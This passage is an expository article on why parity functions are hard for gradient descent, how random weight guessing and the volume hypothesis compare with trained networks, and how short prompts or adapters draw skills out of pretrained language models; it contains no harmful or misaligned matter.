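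If the subset S is secret, describing the function mostly means specifying S. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 input bits out of 50, so specifying one takes about 14 bits. Specifying an arbitrary subset of 100 input bits takes 100 bits, one for each input to mark whether it is included. The code that computes the parity adds a small constant. An untrained network shortens neither description, because its random weights are unrelated to S.

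### Finding the subset with algebra

Let s_i be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't. Every labelled example is then a linear equation, with arithmetic modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0):

s_1·x_1 + s_2·x_2 + … + s_n·x_n = y

For example, suppose a parity on three bits outputs 1 for 110, 1 for 011 and 0 for 111. The equations are s_1 + s_2 = 1, s_2 + s_3 = 1 and s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives s_3 = 1. The second then gives s_2 = 0 and the first gives s_1 = 1, so S contains the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves such equations for any number of bits.

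With 100 unknowns, 100 random examples determine the subset only about 29% of the time, because some equations usually follow from the others. With 110 examples, the subset remains undetermined only about once in 1,000 times. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), solving m equations in d unknowns takes on the order of m·d² operations. That is about 1.1 million here, whereas trying all 2^100 subsets would be infeasible. A secret parity therefore has a very small search cost for a method that treats the examples as equations.

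This method fails when some labels are wrong, because elimination adds equations together and one error spreads to the rest. Finding S when each label has a fixed chance of being wrong is called learning parity with noise. One could keep picking sets of 100 examples until all the labels in a set are right. If 10% of labels are wrong, this takes about 38,000 tries on average. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, it takes about 6 × 10^45.

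Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published the standard algorithm for the noisy problem in 2003. It takes somewhat less than exponential time but far more than polynomial time. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) still uses it as the reference point. A proof in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no randomised algorithm recovers the secret in polynomial time.

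*Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes a similar problem, learning with errors, which uses arithmetic modulo a larger number and small errors in place of flipped bits. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of this problem with extra algebraic structure in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly slower than polynomial. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured systems, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group that reviews cryptographic incidents. Plain parity with noise also lacks this structure, so the algorithm does not appear to affect it.

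With noise, a subset that takes 1,000 bits to write down can be too hard for any known method to find. Without noise, only some search methods, including gradient descent, have trouble finding it.

### Why gradients reveal so little about the subset

The argument is easier to follow if each bit is +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity over S is then the product of the bits in S, which we write as χ_S(x).

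If S and T are different subsets, the product of their parities, χ_S and χ_T, is the parity over the bits that belong to only one of them, because the bits in both cancel. This product is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so χ_S and χ_T agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with two of the three secret bits right is therefore no more accurate than a guess with none right. The password searcher described earlier could flip one bit and see the number of correct bits rise, but accuracy on a parity stays at one half until the guessed subset is exactly right.

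The same fact limits the gradient. Suppose the loss is −y·f(x), averaged over all inputs, where y is the correct label and f(x) the network's output. The slope for a weight w is

∂L/∂w = −E[ χ_S(x) · g(x) ], with g(x) = ∂f(x)/∂w

where E stands for the average over inputs. The function g depends on the network's current weights but not on the labels, so the slope measures how well the secret parity correlates with a function that the network has already fixed. Since different parities are uncorrelated, no single function can correlate well with many of them. If g stays between −1 and 1,

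Σ_S ( E[ χ_S(x) · g(x) ] )² ≤ 1

For the 2^100 subsets of 100 bits, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 2^−100, and a typical slope is at most about 2^−50, or 10^−15. For the 19,600 subsets of 3 out of 50 bits, a typical slope can be as large as 1/140.

In practice, training estimates each slope from a batch of B examples, with a random error of about 1/√B. Detecting a slope of 1/140 therefore takes around 20,000 examples, and detecting a slope of 2^−50 takes about 2^100. With any feasible batch, gradient descent on the 100-bit problem takes almost the same steps whichever subset is correct. Other loss functions have the same problem, because the part of their gradient that depends on the labels has the same form.

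Michael Kearns turned this reasoning into a general bound in 1998. In his statistical-query model, the learner never sees an example. It submits a function of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ. The error within that tolerance may be the least helpful one possible. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the bound for a secret parity over k of n uniformly random bits. A learner that solves the problem with T queries must satisfy

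T / τ² ≥ c · n^k

for some constant c. Each query can single out only about 1/τ² of the candidate subsets, and for a fixed k the number of candidates grows like n^k. If the noise in the answers is constant, the learner needs on the order of n^k queries.

More accurate averages can reduce the number of queries. Barak and colleagues prove that, for one kind of network, the right bits stand out after a single gradient step if the batch size is on the order of n^k · log n. The gradient distance is then one step, but that step uses a very large number of examples.

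The bound also applies only to methods that work with averages. It doesn't cover every form of stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, because a batch of one example is not an average. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, therefore overstates the result when it presents it as ruling out stochastic gradient descent on every network of practical size. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point to earlier proofs that stochastic gradient descent carries out Gaussian elimination when given a sufficiently contrived network and starting point. Nobody trains networks like that in practice, but the proofs show that the difficulty depends on the architecture and starting weights as well as on the function.

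### Progress that the loss does not show

Ordinary networks can learn parities over a few bits and come close to the bound. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of k bits out of n, where k was 2, 3 or 4 and n was 10, 20 or 30. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, eight had a single unit with a zigzag, polynomial or wave-shaped response, and one multiplied several weighted sums of the inputs. Each training step used between 1 and 1,024 fresh examples. With the best of four learning rates, at least a fifth of the runs for every combination of network, problem and batch size reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. For comparison, n^k is 810,000 for the largest problem, 4 of 30 bits. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger power for larger k, although the growth became steeper on longer inputs.

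Randomly guessing weights would do much worse. Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a random network correlating noticeably with a parity over a few bits falls exponentially with the input length n, so the parity has a short description but a tiny prior probability. Gradient descent also doesn't behave like random search. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, when random search would be most likely to succeed, and widening the network to as many as 3 million units didn't speed up learning proportionally.

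The gradient does contain a faint signal about which bits belong to S. Consider one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. Its slope for weight i is the correlation between the label times x_i and a majority vote of the inputs. Multiplying the label by x_i removes bit i from the parity if it belongs to S, leaving k − 1 bits, and adds it otherwise, giving k + 1. A majority vote correlates better with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights have steeper slopes. With 4 relevant bits out of 51, their slopes are about 0.0011 in size and the other 47 are about 0.00007. Telling the two groups apart takes several hundred thousand examples, which gradient descent can accumulate over many small steps.

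Barak and colleagues observed this gradual process in the weights. While the loss stayed flat, the relevant weights slowly grew, and the loss fell only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones. They also proved that an idealised network has an error rate of at least 49% for almost all of training, then quickly becomes perfect. So someone who trains a network for a while and sees no improvement could be wrong to conclude that the behaviour is far away.

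A network with 100 hidden units learned to pick out the 3 relevant bits out of 50 even when 49% of the labels were wrong. Gaussian elimination would fail with that many wrong labels, so the networks were not learning by solving a system of equations.

The distance also depends on the type of network and how often each example is repeated in training. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and simpler layered networks on parities over half of the input bits. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers sometimes did better when trained on a small set of examples repeated many times than on a larger, more varied set. The simpler networks did better on long parities, while the transformers tolerated wrong labels better. The two types of network also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

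### When the subset is known

The statistical-query bound depends on the learner not knowing which subset of bits the parity uses. It implies that every statistical-query method fails on some parity, which may be a different one for each method. If the subset were known, one could start the network at weights that compute the answer. The extreme case is the full parity, which covers all the input bits and is completely described by "Is the number of ones odd?", however long the input is. Yet standard networks fail to learn it in practice once the input is moderately long.

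Shoshani and Shamir proved that this failure occurs for any sufficiently long parity, including the full one, in a common kind of network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and normally distributed starting weights. Training follows the exact gradient of the loss −y·f(x), averaged over all inputs, and adds a little random noise at each step (perturbed gradient descent). A network with |S| + 1 hidden units, where |S| is the number of bits in S, can compute the parity perfectly, which gives a loss of −1. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0. Under their theorem, the loss after T steps is almost certainly still within exp(−|S|/18) of 0, unless T or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|.

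For the full parity over 2,000 bits, with 2,001 hidden units and a standard deviation of 0.01 for both the starting weights and the noise, the theorem covers more than 500 million steps at ordinary step sizes. After those steps, the loss is still within 10^−48 of zero. The theorem's constants are too loose to guarantee anything after 10,000 steps for parities over fewer than about 165 bits, so it doesn't explain failures at those lengths.

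The proof is based on the gradient for a single hidden unit's weights, which depends on how well the parity correlates with whether the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. When the weights are random and the threshold is zero, the average squared correlation is below 6·exp(−|S|/4). The gradient is then so small that noise overwhelms it, and the weights move at random. If the weights all have the same size, the correlation with the full parity is about 1/√|S|, which is large enough to detect. The gradient distance is therefore exponential from the usual random starting weights, but not necessarily from specially chosen ones.

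The full parity function can be described in a few words, but gradient descent in this setting still cannot find it in a reasonable time. Missing information could explain the difficulty with a secret subset, since training has to supply 100 bits and the gradient contains almost none of them, but the full parity has no secret subset to identify. A short description therefore does not by itself mean that training can find a behaviour. Another search method may do far better, and random guessing does find small recurrent networks that compute parity.

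### A downhill path that is nearly flat

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that gradient descent can fail to learn parity for reasons other than getting stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it by multiplying and adding. Such a network computes the full parity if each node passes on the parity of its two inputs.

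Furman and colleagues prove that, for every function such a network can represent, any weights that don't yet compute the function can be changed continuously to reach a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. They also prove that every local minimum is a perfect solution if no smaller weights compute the same function, and they checked this second theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

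A path that never goes uphill can still be almost level. Suppose the tree has 64 input bits and 63 nodes, and every weight is ½. The network then gives "odd" and "even" a score of ½ each, whatever the input. Furman and colleagues call this state "halfway" learned, though its answers are no better than coin flips. Now move all the weights in a straight line towards values that compute the parity exactly. After a fraction t of the way, the loss is proportional to

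(1 − t^63)²

It falls all the way along the line, but nearly all of the drop comes in the last tenth. It has fallen by less than one part in 10^18 at the halfway point, and by only about 0.3% at 90% of the way.

The loss is also very flat in other directions near the starting point. Furman and colleagues prove that within a small distance r of the starting point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1), which is r^33 for n = 64 bits. Each time r halves, this limit shrinks by a factor of 8.6 billion. This is because the output of a node at the bottom of the tree doesn't depend on its two input bits until its weights change. All 32 of these nodes have to change before the network's output can depend on all the bits, and the effects of their small changes multiply.

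Furman and colleagues suggest that this flatness may slow training, but they don't prove that gradient descent ordinarily passes near this point. Their example shows that a downhill path to a solution can exist and still be of no practical use to a method that follows the local slope.

### Training on the intermediate steps

Suppose a teacher also reveals the running parity after each input bit, starting from 0. For 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the last of these is the full parity. Each new value is the parity of the previous value and the next input bit, so the learner can learn this two-bit function instead of finding a function of all the bits at once. The finished function has the same description as it did without the running parities.

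With a secret subset S, the running parities also reveal which bits belong to S. If an input bit is 1, it belongs to S if and only if the running parity changes at that bit. One random example determines membership for about half of the bits, and ten examples determine it for all 100 about nine times out of ten, compared with the more than 100 examples that Gaussian elimination needs. The extra labels therefore provide information about S as well as breaking the problem into easier steps, whereas for the full parity they do only the latter because there is no secret subset.

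Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, tested the value of intermediate steps on the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The model received 16 bits and had to write 16 pairs of bits. It could choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second had to be the parity of that first bit, the input bit in the same position and the second bit of the previous pair. Random guessing produces a correct answer once in 65,536 attempts on average.

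They first fine-tuned the model on 1,024 examples with complete solutions, but this taught it only the format. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, giving a reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and 0.1 for one in the right format. The average reward stayed at 0.1.

Their method, AdaBack, shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. The part it shows shrinks as the model succeeds and grows when it fails. If only the last pair is missing, a random guess is right half the time, so the model soon gets useful feedback. It can then learn the pair before that. In the ideal case, 16 searches of about two attempts each replace one search of 65,536 attempts. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. An older method that reveals parts of the solution without adapting to the model's progress reached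 an average reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and AdaBack had the same starting model, task and 1,024 solutions. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker could reward only a complete answer, while with AdaBack it could reward the model for finishing a partly solved problem. Amani and colleagues found that AdaBack also helped base models on mathematical word problems, but not models that had already seen most of the problem types in earlier training.

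## Functions that random sampling finds and gradient descent misses, and the reverse

Ordinary networks cannot learn long parities by gradient descent, but random guessing can find a recurrent network that computes them. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and feeds its units' outputs back in at the next step, so it can carry information along the sequence. To compute parity, it only has to store one bit, the parity so far, and flip it whenever it reads a 1. It uses the same weights at every step, so a sequence of 500 bits needs no more weights than a sequence of five.

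### Guessing the weights of a recurrent network

Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, tried guess and check on this task. They drew each weight uniformly between −100 and 100 and ran the network on 100 training sequences of 500 to 600 bits. They redrew all the weights until every final output was within 0.1 of the right answer. Their smallest network had one hidden unit and seven weights. A larger one had ten hidden units, each connected to the input, the output and itself, for a total of 52 weights. They also tried this larger network without the self-connections. Every network that passed the check also classified 100 new sequences correctly.

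They compared their results with figures that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues had published for other methods:

| Method | Bits per sequence | Average effort | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 25–50 | 810,000 sequences | 0% |
| Discrete error propagation | 25–50 | 54,000 sequences | 5% |
| Expectation-maximisation (EM) | 250–500 | 3,400 sequences | 12% |
| Guessing, 7 weights | 500–600 | 2,906 guesses | 0% |
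| Guessing, 52 weights | 500–600 | 2,797 guesses | 0% |
| Guessing, 42 weights (no self-connections) | 500–600 | 250 guesses | 0% |

Simulated annealing makes random changes to the weights and accepts fewer of those that increase the error over time. Discrete error propagation sends discrete corrections back through the network instead of gradients. The EM method fits a two-state probabilistic machine.

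Schmidhuber and Hochreiter did not run plain gradient descent, but Bengio and Frasconi used it to train the same seven-weight network in *Credit Assignment through Time* and found that the network did worse as the sequences got longer. Of the six methods in the original comparison by Bengio's group, only simulated annealing reached zero error on sequences of 25 to 50 bits.

The table makes guessing look slightly better than it was, because Bengio and Frasconi counted the training sequences they showed to the network, and a single guess can use up to 100 of these. Most bad guesses fail on one of the first few sequences, so each guess probably uses only a few. At that rate, it is doubtful that guessing needed less data than the EM method, but guessing did reach zero error, unlike the EM method.

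An average of 2,906 guesses implies a prior probability of about 1 in 2,900, so a seed of about 12 bits specifies the network. For the network with 42 weights, 8 bits are enough, so a larger network can be easier to guess than a smaller one.

The range of the weights can determine whether random sampling solves parity. cybertronai's *rs-parity*, an undated replication with two hidden units, drew weights between −30 and 30 and solved sequences of 500 bits in all ten runs, with a median of about 12,800 guesses. With weights between −1 and 1, it found no solution in 100,000 guesses at any sequence length. Large weights push the units to their extreme values, which gives the network the switch-like behaviour it needs to store a bit.

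The saturated weights that make parity easy to find by random guessing probably also make it hard for gradient descent to reach. Bengio and Frasconi describe a proof that if a recurrent network stores a bit in a way that small amounts of noise can't corrupt, its gradient with respect to an early input shrinks exponentially with the number of steps since that input.

In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) added random noise of up to 0.2 to each input, which raised the average number of guesses for the seven-weight network from 2,906 to 41,400. With this noise, an EM-type method was much faster than guessing. They recommend guessing as a check on whether a benchmark is too easy, but say they would never use it for realistic tasks.

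On another task, guessing failed and gradient descent succeeded. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, gave a network a long sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, with two of them marked, and at the end asked it for the sum of those two. Guessing did not solve the task in reasonable time with any architecture they tried. An LSTM trained by gradient descent learned it after an average of 74,000 training sequences when each sequence had at least 100 numbers, and after 853,000 when each had at least 1,000. It got at most 3 of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

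An LSTM has memory units that pass their contents to the next step with a weight of exactly 1, so gradients neither shrink nor grow as they pass back through these units. The adding task also requires the network to store numbers precisely. This takes precise weights, which random draws rarely provide, whereas rough weights are enough for parity.

### Probability before and after fitting the data

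Guess and check has to fit the training data before it can return anything. Let S be the training data, P(S) the chance that a random draw fits them, and P(f) the prior probability of a function f. If f fits the data, its share of the draws that pass is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Statisticians call this the posterior probability of f. Taking logarithms gives

log2(1/P(f)) = log2(1/P(S)) + log2(1/P(f | S))

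The length of the seed for f is the number of bits needed to fit the data plus the number needed to single out f among the functions that fit. For the recurrent parity network, fitting the 100 training sequences takes nearly all of the 12 bits. A network that fits them almost certainly computes parity, since every network that did so also got the test sequences right. If all labellings of the 100 sequences were equally likely, fitting them would have taken about 2^100 guesses.

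The volume hypothesis is that gradient training ends at a function f with probability close to P(f | S), the share of the weights fitting the training set S that compute f. If this is right, the optimiser only lowers the loss, and the architecture determines which solutions training is likely to reach. We could then measure the inductive bias of training without training a network.

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. In the strong form, training draws weights with a density proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the density of the starting distribution and L is the loss. They think the strong form is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent is noisier in some directions than in others. In the weak form, training only has to end in each region of low loss with a probability proportional to that region's prior probability.

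Both forms are about training runs that reach a low loss, so neither implies that gradient descent will find the recurrent parity network, which random guessing finds easily.

### Where training and sampling agree

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the hypothesis on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, with new starting weights each time, and stopped each run once the network classified every image correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and counted each pattern of answers as one function, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

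Sampling random networks until one fit 10,000 images was infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers. They drew a million samples from it.

Training and sampling had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the samples. A few dozen of them accounted for 90% of both. A function's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under sampling, although the average pattern has a probability of only about 10^−30. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers and architectures, and on film reviews and photographs of clothing.

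The two methods agreed much less when 20% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs. In the other three quarters of runs, training ended at functions that sampling never produced. These functions were also worse, since the average test error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% after sampling.

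Mingard and colleagues suggest that with correct labels, a few functions take up so much more of weight space than the others that any bias in the optimiser hardly matters. With random labels, the differences in volume are smaller and the optimiser has more influence. It still has some influence with correct labels. Training one network with batches of 512 images instead of 32 raised its average error from 1.1% to 2.7%.

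This method can only compare functions common enough to turn up in a million runs. A function that training reaches once in a billion runs would not appear, whether or not its volume predicted that rate.

### Guess and check as networks grow

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used guess and check directly, without the infinite-width approximation. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of training images, so they limited each training set to two classes and at most a few dozen images.

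With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, networks found by guessing were right on 82.8% of test images on average. Gradient descent scored 83.6% when its starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, the range Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used in an earlier study that supported the volume hypothesis. With the usual, smaller starting weights, it scored 96.3%.

Large starting weights hinder gradient descent because they make the network's outputs large. The loss is then close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training nearly stops. The range from which guess and check samples weights makes no difference, because multiplying all the weights of a layer in a ReLU network by a positive number leaves the classification unchanged.

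Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Widening it made gradient descent more accurate but had almost no effect on guess and check, and the chance that a random network fitted the training images stayed the same. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate and made random networks less likely to fit the training images. The accuracy of gradient descent stayed the same or fell, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

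Further training with gradient descent also improved the test accuracy of almost all the networks that guess and check had found, even though they already classified every training image correctly. Their accuracy rose to about the level that gradient descent reaches from ordinary starting weights. The functions that generalise best therefore take up only a small part of the weights that fit 16 images, yet gradient descent tends to find them, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for these networks.

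The size of the training set may explain much of the difference from Mingard and colleagues' results. A great many functions fit sixteen images, so the optimiser's biases can strongly affect which one training finds. After 10,000 images, a few dozen functions account for most of the probability. Mingard and colleagues also found that training and sampling agreed more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

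### When a small network could have produced the labels

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that guess and check generalises if some small network, the teacher, could have produced the labels, even when the student, the network whose weights one guesses, is much larger.

Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Such a student always fits the data, so guess and check stops after 1/p draws on average, if not before. In effect, it chooses from about 1/p candidates, all drawn without looking at the data. A candidate that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs passes N random examples with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any bad candidate passes is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which becomes tiny once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The exact theorem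 guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N > [ ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ) ] / ε

It remains to show that p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight takes one of Q values with equal probability, that zero is one of these values, and that a unit with input 0 outputs 0, as a ReLU unit does. A student then matches the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and the connections from all other units into these copies are zero. The remaining weights can be anything. For one hidden layer, with d inputs, k hidden units in the teacher and m in the student, this gives

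log2(1/p) ≤ ( k·(d + 1) + m + 1 ) · log2 Q

An extra hidden unit adds d + 2 weights to the student but adds only the bits for one weight to the bound, because its outgoing weight has to be zero and its other weights can take any value. The theorem is therefore consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width hardly affects guess and check.

For most real tasks, nobody knows how small the teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would account for the 25% error of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet if a teacher network of about 159,000 weights could produce the labels, but nobody knows whether such a network exists.

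### Applying the theorem to parity

The teacher can be a parity function, so it seems that most sampled solutions could compute a parity that gradient descent cannot learn. This is an inference from the theorem, and Buzaglo and colleagues do not state it.

A teacher with 2,000 hidden ReLU units can compute the full parity of 2,000 bits, written as 0s and 1s. For each j from 0 to 1,999, one unit outputs the number of 1s in the input minus j, or zero if that is negative. Output weights of 2, −4, 4, −4 and so on, with a constant of −1, make the total switch between −1 and 1 with each additional 1 in the input. All these weights are whole numbers that fit into 12 bits.

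For a student with 20,000 hidden units, the bound on log2(1/p) is about 48 million bits. By the theorem, about 3.3 billion random examples are then enough to give an error of at most 1% with 99% probability. By a corollary, for at least 99% of training sets of about this size, a randomly sampled weight setting that fits the data has a more than 99% chance of agreeing with the parity on more than 99% of inputs.

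Gradient descent, by contrast, makes almost no progress on this parity. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem covers this case for any number of hidden units that isn't exponentially large in the input length. They draw the starting weights from a normal distribution rather than from a list of whole numbers, so the theorems don't describe exactly the same network.

Guess and check would not find the parity in practice either, and this can be proved for a parity over a secret subset of the 2,000 bits. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so no network can agree with both on 99% of them. The probabilities that a random network matches each of the 2^2,000 possible parities therefore add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 2^−2,000. For a typical secret parity, a random network that fits enough examples almost certainly matches the parity, but the chance of drawing such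 a network is negligible.

This shows that a high posterior probability does not guarantee that either method can find the function. It is not a counterexample to the volume hypothesis, because gradient descent never fits the data.

### A trained language model that sampling would never produce

Gradient descent produced Pythia 31M, a network that random sampling would never find. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the seed needed to produce it by random sampling would be about 1.2 billion bits long, more than twice the 0.5 billion bits needed to store its weights at 16 bits each.

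Anyone who has the training text can use a far shorter description, a script that retrains the model from the same starting weights with the text in the same order. Even a 100-kilobyte script would be only 800,000 bits. The text runs to hundreds of gigabytes, so this description is short only if the text isn't counted. The new run would also have to repeat the original arithmetic closely enough to end at nearly the same model.

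The estimate leaves out networks that predict text equally well but make different mistakes, so the chance of drawing an equally good language model must be higher, though nobody has estimated by how much.

Even for Pythia's exact behaviour, the estimate is probably too low, because random sampling rarely hits the few long directions that account for most of the volume. The formula for the volume shows how strong this effect can be. If r(u) is the distance one can move from the trained weights in direction u before the behaviour changes, and n is the number of weights, then

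volume = constant × average over directions of r(u)^n

With n = 31 million, a direction in which one can move just 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with half its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 10. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary, so nearly every sampled distance is about 1.41. The ellipsoid's true volume is that of a ball of radius 3.16, the geometric mean of the semi-axes. With 31 million dimensions, a typical estimate would be too small by a factor of about 10^10,900,000.

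Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions where the model's behaviour changes slowly, which they infer from records that the Adam optimiser keeps during training. This raised their estimates for Pythia. The estimator is right on average, so it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of 1,000, and a larger estimate is therefore almost always better. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

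Leaving out the copies of the model with reordered units matters much less, since reordering 1,000 units accounts for only about 8,500 bits.

The estimate of 1.2 billion bits averages about 39 bits per weight, which seems high if 16 bits are enough to store one. Part of this could be real, because training may move weights far outside the range of their starting distribution, and a weight six standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution adds about 26 bits for its position alone. The rest may be an artefact of the estimator.

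Even a very small prior probability is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, which concerns only the functions that fit the data. Fitting the training text could account for most of the 1.2 billion bits, in which case Pythia's function might be fairly typical of the networks that fit the text equally well. Nobody has measured what share of the bits it accounts for.

Scherlis and Belrose have some indirect evidence on a smaller scale. They trained an image network with 3.4 million weights to classify its training images correctly but do badly on certain others. By their estimate, this network occupied a smaller volume than the same network after ordinary training, as the hypothesis predicts. They suggest testing the hypothesis more directly by estimating the share of starting weights from which training reaches a given behaviour.

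## Skills a pretrained language model shows after a small change

No feasible amount of random guessing would produce a language model from scratch, but a very small change to a pretrained one can greatly improve its answers. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, this is because a language model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. The hypothesis came from the experiment in which training on a thousand examples made a pretrained model follow instructions.

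The superficial alignment hypothesis says that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later tuning mostly teaches it a format. Researchers could not settle whether this was true because they had not agreed on what "knowledge" and "format" meant. Some critics pointed out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best score. Others counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the output layer could bring it out, and arithmetic reasoning failed that test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of description length, as the claim that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can read the pretrained weights. They set no threshold for "short", but plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

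### Prompts, compressed examples and adapters

The researchers tested three open models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B). The tasks were grade-school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard set, English-to-French translation, and instructions that a script can verify, such as "do not use commas". They wrote three kinds of program.

A prompt program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, compressed using the model itself. Arithmetic coding uses log2(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The program uses the same model to decompress the text, then puts it before each question.

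The second kind of program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them one batch at a time and takes a gradient step on each batch. All 395,000 arithmetic examples come to about 30 million bits. The third kind contains the weights of an adapter, at 16 bits each, or fewer if the precision is also learned. Each program also includes a short Python script. Prompts generally gave the best scores at the shortest program lengths, compressed examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

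Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. The program may use a prompt, in which case the script takes up 3,704 of those bits and the prompt only about 650. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a 100-point scale.

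All these lengths are upper bounds, and some are very loose. SmolLM3's GSM8K score kept rising until about 50 billion bits, the size of a complete set of new 16-bit weights. A program containing all those weights would work just as well without the pretrained model. But the weights came from fine-tuning on the 395,000 examples, and a script that repeats the fine-tuning would need only about 30 million bits.

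The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. For the compressed examples, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training sets of 8 to 32,768 examples as well as the full set, each at two learning rates. They trained every adapter on the full set, even when the finished adapter was small.

### Before and after pretraining

Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot measure how long the shortest working program would be without a model, so they compare pretrained weights with random ones. With random weights, Olmo3 7B got at most 1.1% of the GSM8K problems right with any program they used, compared with a best score of 67.6% after pretraining.

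The 1.1% is the best their methods could do, but a better program certainly exists. A list of the pretrained weights is a program of about 112 billion bits that would give the random network the pretrained one's abilities. The comparison does show that the prompts, examples and adapters did not contain the skill by themselves.

The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, the further training that developers give a model before release, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no additional gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this drop in program length could be partly explained by the post-training data of both Olmo3 and SmolLM3, which included GSM8K training problems or material derived from them. Post-training may have put into the weights much of the information that the longer programs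 had to supply.

Gröger and colleagues tested when during pretraining a skill becomes easy to bring out. They trained their constant vectors, one per layer, on 15 successive checkpoints of Olmo2 7B. After only 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the vectors raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens. The earlier checkpoints serve as controls because they had the same architecture, adapter and training examples. The later success must therefore depend on what pretraining added in between.

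### An adapter with thirteen numbers

The shortest adapters are far smaller than a prompt. LoRA at its smallest setting trains about 2.5 million numbers on Qwen2.5 7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), and a reduced version called LoRA-XS trains 196. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can go down to a single number. It changes a table of weights W to

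W′ = W + U Σ (v_1·P_1 + … + v_u·P_u) Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V describe the few directions in which W acts most strongly, and the matrices P_1 to P_u are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u, which many weight matrices in the network can share.

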